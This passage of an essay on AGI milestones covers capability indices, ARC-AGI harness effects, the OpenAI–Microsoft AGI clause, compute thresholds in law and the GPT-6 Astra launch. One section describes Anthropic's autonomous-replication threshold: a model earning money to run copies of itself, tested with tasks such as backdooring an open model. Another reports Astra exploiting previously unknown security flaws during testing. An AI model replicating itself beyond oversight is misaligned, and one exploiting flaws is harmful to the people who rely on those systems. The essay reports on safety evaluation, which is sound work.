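The equation has many equally good solutions, because adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves its predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 collection of pronoun puzzles, to 0 and its α to 1. This gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande, so the test barely separates them. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 3, it predicts 6% for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-5. Each benchmark is informative over only a short stretch of the scale, and benchmarks with overlapping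 stretches can be linked to cover a longer range.

The published index uses a more readable scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index has no natural unit, so a score of 174 means little beyond how it compares with other models' scores. Ho and colleagues tried converting capability scores into METR's time horizon and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85). Their formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, not far from METR's own figure.

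The index takes little work to extend, since other people keep making benchmarks. But adding a benchmark means fitting the equation again, which may shift old scores. The newest benchmarks also tend to look harder than they are until some model does well on them. A milestone of "180 on the Epoch index" should therefore name the version of the index, just as one based on the time horizon should name the set of tasks.

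Ho and colleagues admit that no single number captures what a model can do. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. These differences were small enough for the index to work, but it would have failed with a system as narrow as Deep Blue. That failure would be an advantage over a yes-or-no milestone, because large gaps between predicted and actual scores would be a sign that a new kind of system had arrived and that the old scale might not suit it.

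### ARC-AGI, a test rewritten after each advance

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that handles saturation differently. Its makers, now the nonprofit ARC Prize, publish a new version when AI does well on the old one. They define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, so each version tests things that ordinary people pick up quickly and AI does not.

| Version | Launched | What the test requires | An early score | A later score |
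|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of colored grids, then apply it | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | Preview of o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules that interact or depend on context | o3: 3% (May 2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Play unfamiliar games without instructions, and discover the goal | GPT-5.5: 0.43% (May 2026) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

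The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years before a reasoning model beat it by writing out many possible solutions to each puzzle. The AI researcher François Chollet had designed it so that memorized knowledge would help very little, and pretrained models did badly on it even as they passed law exams. The second version was meant to be hard for reasoning models, but better ones solved most of it after eleven months. The third version requires the model to act, so a chain of thought about a fixed picture is not enough. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% in May, and by September an agent had almost finished the test.

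ARC Prize had also expected AI to need far more moves than people to learn a game, even after it could win. It tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many moves people take. With the better of its two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Rewriting a test this way keeps it interesting but makes it a poor record of progress. A reader who saw only scores on the latest version would have thought in March 2025, and again in March 2026, that AI's abilities had fallen to almost nothing. Choosing tasks because current models fail them also exaggerates how far those models are behind people. The series is three successive thresholds, which the Epoch method could join into one scale if some of the same models took neighboring versions.

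ARC Prize does not treat the September result as proof of AGI. It said at the launch that even a perfect score would not be proof, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same test, run with different harnesses. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can pass visible notes to itself from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of a long session so the model can keep using it.

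OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix: retaining reasoning and switching on the condensing. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

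For Astra, memory mattered much more than reasoning effort. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to repeat the same reasoning.

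OpenAI declared the start of an "AGI era" based on the higher score. The complaint in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right, because nobody can use a model without some harness, and the standard one is no more natural than OpenAI's. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. That makes it suitable for comparing models, but someone who wants to know what AI can do for a customer or a criminal should look at the best harness the customer or criminal could get.

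The ranking of models can also depend on this choice. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. If the criterion had been only "the first model to score 75% on ARC-AGI-3", a judge could not have decided whether it was met in September or November. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two kinds of result.

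A milestone writer should therefore describe the whole system, including its memory. The ARC series has an example of each of the other parts.

**Tools.** In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game, it built a route finder, then added modules for fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

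**Attempts.** The preview of o3 scored 87.5% on the first version when it generated 1,024 candidate solutions for each puzzle, and 75.7% when it generated six. The number of attempts matters even more when a judge accepts the best of several. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

**Cost.** Entrants in ARC Prize's public contest had $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the test's second version under that limit. A few months later, Deep Think solved 84.6% without the limit. A higher score doesn't always cost more, though. A limit of $20,000 for the whole test would have admitted Astra's 99.9% and excluded its 62.7%.

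**Training data.** OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice. The rules allowed this, but it meant that the format was not new to the model. Limits on training data are hard to enforce, as the Metaculus clause about SAT exams showed. It is easier to keep the test questions private and state whether developers may train on similar ones.

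The writer must also decide whether to fix the harness permanently. A fixed harness makes scores comparable across years, but it may handicap later models that work differently, as happened here. An open rule such as "any harness on sale to the public" avoids this problem, but a jump in the score may then come from better software around an unchanged model. Where testers can afford it, the best solution is to run both and label them, as ARC Prize does.

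### Which value matters

The objection to scales is that they only postpone the decision about when a government should start to worry. Somebody still has to pick a threshold, such as eight hours or 180 points, and that choice needs a linking assumption just as the choice of a chess title did.

There is good evidence that high scores on a scale don't have an obvious meaning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Scores are also easier to predict than their consequences. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined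 annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the best-known scale is badly misleading. Naam compares 80% horizons extrapolated from Epoch index scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for research work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap may come from who was timed, since METR's contractors were new to each project. If the companies timed staff who knew their projects well, their horizons would be much shorter for the same ability. The rest of the gap is probably there because real research is much messier than a test.

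But postponing the decision is often useful. A ministry can record what AI is doing in its economy when the horizon is one hour, and again when it is eight, before choosing the value that should trigger a policy. If it chooses badly, it can change the value and keep the earlier measurements. It can also estimate how late a mistake would make the warning. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, setting the value twice too high delays the warning by 3.6 months. Even Naam's factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or a year and a half. By contrast, nobody can say how late the Montezuma's Revenge criterion will be.

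That calculation assumes that horizons in real work grow as fast as horizons on tests, and Naam reports that they don't. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap widened. If this continues, the link between the scale and research ability will keep weakening, and no choice of line will make the scale a good stand-in for that ability. Anyone who adopts a scale should therefore also measure a small sample of the work they care about, and check every few months whether the two measures are still rising together.

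## Tying a contract or law to a milestone

A ministry that only monitors a scale can later decide that a different value matters. Once money or a legal duty depends on the value, any change leaves someone worse off, and people dispute wording that nobody minded in a forecast. The best-known example is a clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

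### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed the money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The announcement described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to world-expert level, as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

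The contract's own definition of AGI was easier to meet. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter. A machine could meet that definition without composing like Bach, so the two descriptions could have given dates for AGI that were years apart.

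Neither description came with a test, but OpenAI wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). The board had six members, according to Fanatical Futurist (2023), and ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, so OpenAI could decide when Microsoft's rights under the contract ended. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early.

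A later agreement apparently replaced this judgment with a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

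People made fun of this definition, and it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could meet it without AGI by earning $100 billion from advertising next to a mediocre chatbot. If several companies built AGI at once, competition might keep prices so low that none of them earned enough to meet it. But Microsoft wanted a return on its investment, and profit measures that very well. The definition also worked equally well for any AI paradigm.

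Even so, the sum could have risen over time. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave a target of $92 billion. California Insider reports that the target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. If the profit definition followed that target, Microsoft's part alone would have passed $190 billion after four increases. AGI would then have become harder to reach every year for reasons unrelated to AI. The phrase "able to generate" could also have caused a dispute, because someone would have had to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

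Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in October 2025, summarized in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

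A panel is fairer than one side's board, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how they would apply the definition. Only OpenAI could start the process, and it had a strong reason to do so. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%.

The two chief executives also had very different ideas of what AGI meant. According to Reuters, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed such announcements as benchmark hacking and wanted to see the world economy grow by 10% a year.

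In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they dropped both. Under the terms published on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's license lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

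| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What would end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's license would not cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems can earn about $100 billion | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Revenue share, exclusive rights, and access to research methods (by 2030 in any case) |
| April 2026 | They no longer need to | Revenue share in 2030 and the license in 2032, whatever happens in AI |

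### What fixed dates gain and give up

A judge can apply a fixed date by checking the calendar. Neither company gains by exaggerating or playing down what a model can do, and investors considering OpenAI's stock can estimate what it will owe. A date also keeps its meaning when the methods of AI change, because it doesn't depend on them.

The drawback is that the license no longer depends on when AGI arrives. The original clause was supposed to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial license. Now Microsoft will be able to use AGI for five years if it arrives in 2027, but will lose its license eight years too early if AGI arrives in 2040. The nonprofit gave up whatever protection the clause offered, although it is doubtful how much that was, since both sides could have fought over the clause in court for years.

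Other industries have found something in between. Reuters describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. These bonds now tend to use triggers anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, it often promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

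An observable trigger can still fail to detect the event it was chosen to track. A storm can flatten a town while the nearest wind gauge shows a moderate reading, and investors in a catastrophe bond tied to that gauge then keep their money. Buyers and sellers accept this risk because they can estimate it from decades of records. Nobody has such records for AGI, and no agency approves it the way the FDA approves drugs.

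A contract can also combine a trigger with a final date, as the October 2025 terms did for research methods. Microsoft's access would have ended in 2030 even if the panel had never reached a decision. Amazon's commitment to invest in OpenAI also has a final date. According to GeekWire, Amazon must invest a further $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone redacted in the public filing, but the commitment expires at the end of 2028. Some reporters guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which sounds like a denial but doesn't rule out a payment that starts then.

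### Training compute as a legal threshold

The October 2025 terms also included a milestone based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said only that these thresholds were much larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

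Governments also set thresholds by training compute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026.

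Lawmakers wrote these thresholds with pretraining in mind. For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of connections × number of pieces of text

Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The thresholds were based on the assumption that models with more pretraining would be better at nearly everything, including dangerous tasks. The evidence for this was strong in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model available then, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations.

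Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, and turned it into the reasoning model R1 with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, published in January 2025, R1 solved about 80% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics contest, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI's estimates put above the threshold, solved 9%. More careful counting would not fix this, because the EU and California already include reinforcement learning in the total, and an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more mathematical ability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

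Neither law's threshold counts the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, without changing its training compute. GPT-6 Astra's widely varying scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example.

The third difficulty is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with an Alibaba model of about 7.6 billion connections. By the formula above, the small model's pretraining had taken about 8 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the European threshold, and the extra training added very little. After distillation, it solved 55% of the same contest problems. California's law counts the computation a developer uses to train a model and later change it, but not the computation somebody else used to train the stronger model. New York legislators tried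 to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilling cost more than $5 million.

All of this leads to misses. False alarms also become more common as computing gets cheaper, because a fixed compute threshold then covers more ordinary models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, most of which would have worried few people by then.

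Defenders of compute thresholds know about these problems. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no other measure is as practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when a regulator can still ask for precautions but nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Training compute is also easy to calculate, hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips, and low for nearly all small firms and universities. They want to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for proper testing, which would then determine what safeguards each model needs.

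That is a good defense against the false alarms, since an unnecessary round of tests costs a large developer little, but a weaker one against misses, because a filter does nothing about the models it lets through. Its supporters can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, and that distillation needs a strong teacher, which will normally have crossed the threshold already. This seems right for a regulator who wants early warning of a new ability. But someone who wants to know how many people can have that ability a year later should not rely on training compute at all. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any fixed threshold.

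How much this matters depends on how easily officials can correct the number. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is harmless. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce update the number even more quickly, but the next president could abolish the whole scheme in a day. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European design is the best of these for a measure known to be growing outdated, because the Commission can act on a single dangerous model without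 first agreeing on a better number.

### How Anthropic reworded a safety threshold

A company can change its own rules faster than a legislature can change a law. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. One threshold concerned *autonomous replication*, meaning that a model could keep itself running without human help, for example by earning money and paying for more copies of itself. Anthropic looked for early signs of this with tasks such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. It treated the result as a warning if a model could do half of the tasks, each at least 10% of the time.

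In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach if it could do, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to further tests but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said such autonomy is a step towards the real dangers, which include AI that greatly speeds up research in a dangerous field or runs copies of itself that are hard to shut down. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for AI research, which a model would meet if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

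The change made sense because developers were about to sell agents designed to work alone for hours, which made the old threshold likely to produce a false alarm. But the new checkpoint was also soon outdated. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, well past the top of the range.

A company that rewords a threshold just before its models reach it may have found a better measure, or may want to avoid the expense of the safeguards. Outsiders have trouble telling which. A published reason helps, especially if the company gives it long before any model comes close to the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it admitted that its models had approached some of the thresholds and that it often could not tell whether they had passed them.

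### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 129 days after it agreed on fixed dates with Microsoft. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler writes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

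Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) notes that in Huang's post, the sentence about AGI comes between one about chips already in use and one about chips still to come. A few days earlier, Musk had made a prediction that more closely resembles a milestone, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do all digital work by itself.

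Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, suggests that OpenAI uses the word when it benefits financially. The timing is suspicious, but the incentives don't fit that explanation very well. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI before April than after. A simpler explanation is that the new contract made the word safe to use loosely. Tech Trenches is more convincing when it points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work and the closest thing it has to a test of its own definition.

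According to Huxiu, Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws during its tests. Specific findings like this help a hospital or a bank decide what to do next far more than the news that AGI has arrived. Even so, no regulator had to approve the model before its release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

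The AGI Society, an association of researchers, tried to supply the missing test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore set Astra's results beside the tests that people had proposed over the decades. They include Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test, along with several others:

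- In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.
- In the Coffee Test, which is named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- In the Robot Student Test, a machine enrolls at a university and earns a degree.
- Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten difficult tasks, such as following the plot of a film it has never seen, and would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

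The comparison shows that little of this had been tried with Astra. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, which is a weak substitute because success at imitating people depends so much on the prompt. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities in the list. The existing results were uneven, with Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

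The AGI Society also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet examined the solution. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. Crediting Astra with the whole achievement combines two systems, which the word "unified" in the Metaculus question was meant to prevent.

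People who agreed about Astra's abilities still disagreed about AGI, so more test results would not have settled the argument. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in Scientific American. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and today's models don't.

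Such disagreements appear late because, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has explained, a definition can be adequate while the thing it describes is far away but turn out to be vague when it comes close. In 2019 no machine came near outperforming people at most economically valuable work, whether measured by tasks, hours or wages, so OpenAI and Microsoft did not have to choose among these measures. By February 2026 the best models matched professionals on most of GDPval but on very little of the Remote Labor Index. If OpenAI had declared AGI that month, the panel would have had to decide which benchmark was closer to the contract's meaning, and about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the answer.

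## Writing the rules for judging and revision, with one stale milestone rewritten

OpenAI and Microsoft had at least agreed on who would settle a dispute about AGI. Most milestones, including the Loebner silver medal, have no rules for what to do when their wording becomes outdated. A writer can set those rules in advance.

### When the wording no longer fits

The simplest policy is to apply the text anyway. Metaculus does this "whenever possible" and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the criteria differently, at least one may get a bad score without having made a mistake, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two questions.

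A question's rules can give a clear answer that everybody knows is wrong. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment, citing national security, so the market paid out as if there had been no launch. Gil points out that the harm depends on who sees such a gap coming. These traders apparently didn't, so their prices were informative about missiles, but those who had correctly bet on a launch lost money. If they had seen it, they would have bet on whether the department would confirm a launch, and anyone interested in missiles would have learned little from the prices. Forecasts of weakly general AI are less informative for the same reason, because the forecasters know about the Montezuma's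 Revenge requirement.

A judge can also cancel the question. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but events have overturned a key assumption. (It closed its question about the Loebner silver medal as ambiguous, but by these definitions annulment seems to fit better.) Nobody gets a score in either case. This is fair, but people resent losing the work they put into a forecast, and some will avoid questions that look likely to end this way. With AI milestones, changes of paradigm overturn assumptions, so a site will also tend to cancel the questions that would have let forecasters show they saw the change coming.

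Forecasters can at least predict whether a question will be cancelled. On Augur, a blockchain-based market, traders could buy contracts that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid, so everybody else could treat a high price as a warning. Manifold's market on whether the stricter Metaculus question is too weak does something similar for staleness. It resolves when the Metaculus question does, and if its creator can't decide whether the winning system deserves to be called AGI, it will probably resolve to the average opinion of a couple of AI safety researchers. Anyone who publishes a milestone could easily add a companion question like this. A rising price would suggest that the milestone needs review.

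A *resolution council* is a named group that judges whether AI has met a milestone when the wording doesn't settle it. In 2019 the people behind the database of 76 AI questions set one up on a trial basis. Their example was a forecast from 2000 that by 2020 a program would be able to teach itself superhuman Othello by self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero method could very probably have done it, but nobody had bothered to try, so the forecast was strictly wrong. A council can rule on whether an attempt would have worked. Members were to promise publicly to meet on a set date, about once a quarter, and spend around three hours on each batch of questions for a token payment. They would vote without having to give reasons, which is a weakness if a milestone may stay open for ten years, because later members will need those reasons to rule consistently.

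Councils have drawbacks too. Forecasters have to predict how the members will rule as well as how AI will develop, and where money is at stake they may suspect a member of betting on the result. A council also helps only if its members will know more than the forecasters do now. In 2030 they will probably know whether a lab could have built a certain system in 2029, but like everyone else they will have to guess how likely the next model is to copy itself across the internet.

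Some sites will not accept an outside council. Metaculus tells question writers to leave every resolution to its own staff, and rejects most questions that would take the staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. So if a milestone needs an elaborate test, someone else has to run it and publish a result that the staff can look up.

If there is a council, its members should follow the wording when it is clear and consult the writer's intention when it is not. They will sometimes disagree about whether the wording is clear, but the rule makes it harder for them to overturn a plain result because they dislike it.

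### Letting a panel vote

For some questions, a majority of the forecasters decides whether the milestone has been met, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question on AGI. Such a question stays meaningful as AI changes, because people who vote in 2040 will apply what they know about AI in 2040. But forecasters then have to predict the majority's opinion, and the panel's first report showed how easily people confuse that with predicting the event.

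The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at that date, choose each description as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. Another is certain that progress will not be rapid, but thinks half the panel will call it rapid. The panel's scoring rule penalizes squared errors, so both do best by answering 50%. Even small doubts about the panel's judgment can skew an answer. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects nine in ten panelists to report it if it happens and one in ten to report it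 if it doesn't. That expert should answer 18%, nearly twice their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. At least one respondent later admitted misreading the question.

The institute chose this design because researchers can score a prediction about a vote, but they can't score a belief about "rapid progress" until somebody decides whether it happened. In December 2025 the institute nevertheless revised its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the rapid description fits best. One critic suggested asking experts for both their own probability of rapid progress and their prediction of the vote, so that readers learn what the experts believe and researchers still have something to score. That seems right for any milestone that depends on a vote, but if voters' standards rise with the technology, a majority may still never form.

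### Naming a successor test

A writer can also name a replacement for a test that closes or becomes too easy, but a careless replacement may be worse than none. Some questions specify that if a source stops publishing, its last figure stands. This rule is clear, but for a leaderboard on the defunct Papers with Code, it would have kept the recorded level of AI ability at its 2025 value. Naming "the latest version of the test" carries the opposite risk, because a threshold of 85% on the latest version of ARC-AGI would become harder to reach whenever AI got close to it.

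A successor clause should keep the milestone equally difficult when a new test replaces the old one. If systems that score about 85% on the old test score about 30% on the new one, the new threshold should be 30%. Testers can make this comparison only if they run some systems on both tests, so they should start using the successor while the old test still separates the leading systems.

### Three routes to yes

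The database of 76 questions has a rule that combines several of these methods. One question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on high-school mathematics by 2021, using problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper. The answer is yes in any of three cases:

- There is a credible report of a neural network scoring at least 70% on those problems.
- A council of experts considers it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a network if it tried.
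- A neural network achieves something on another benchmark that the council considers equally impressive, again with 95% confidence.

The second route covers tests that nobody has run. If the question on weakly general AI had included such a clause, a council could have ruled on the Montezuma's Revenge requirement without waiting for anyone to play the game. The third route helps when researchers move to a different benchmark.

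But satisfying any of the three routes counts as meeting the milestone. The rule therefore makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, because AI now has three ways to meet the milestone without the concern having arrived. The database acknowledged part of this problem, which is that the best score on a benchmark can overstate progress if developers have tuned their system to it, but offered no good general remedy.

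One remedy is to let the council judge a milestone unmet even though a system has passed the named test, if it is 95% confident that the system's method doesn't carry over to the capability of concern. To prevent abuse, the council would have to name something that a system with that capability should be able to do, and show that this one can't do it. For Deep Blue, it would have been enough to show that it couldn't answer a question about checkmate.

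The 95% bar also makes the official date later than when most members became convinced, because a council that is 90% sure must vote no. That delay suits a contract in which a premature yes is expensive, but a 50% bar would be more useful for a milestone meant as a warning.

### Revision and moving the goalposts

People who have followed AI for a long time may object to these revisions. They have seen skeptics choose a test and then, once AI passes it, say the test never measured intelligence. A review clause or a council's veto might just be a more respectable way of moving the goalposts, and AI will never meet a milestone that people can revise after every success.

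This does happen, and companies can do it too, by raising a safety threshold just before their own model reaches it. But people who never revise a milestone would have to keep treating a chess title as a sign of general intelligence. The rules for revision should make it possible to tell a justified correction from an excuse.

The best protection is to write down the concern, with a date, before anyone knows the result. People revising the milestone can then argue only that it tracks that concern badly. Hofstadter's 1979 remark about a chess program that would rather discuss poetry came close to this. Deep Blue couldn't talk, so it was fair to think less of chess as a milestone. Dropping poetry as well, now that chatbots discuss it fluently, would be much harder to justify.

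A reason for revising should also apply to both successes and failures. Someone who discounts a success because its method was irrelevant to the concern should be equally willing to discount a failure with an irrelevant cause, such as nobody having run the test. For example, in Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey forecasts, the comments led to one changed verdict in each direction.

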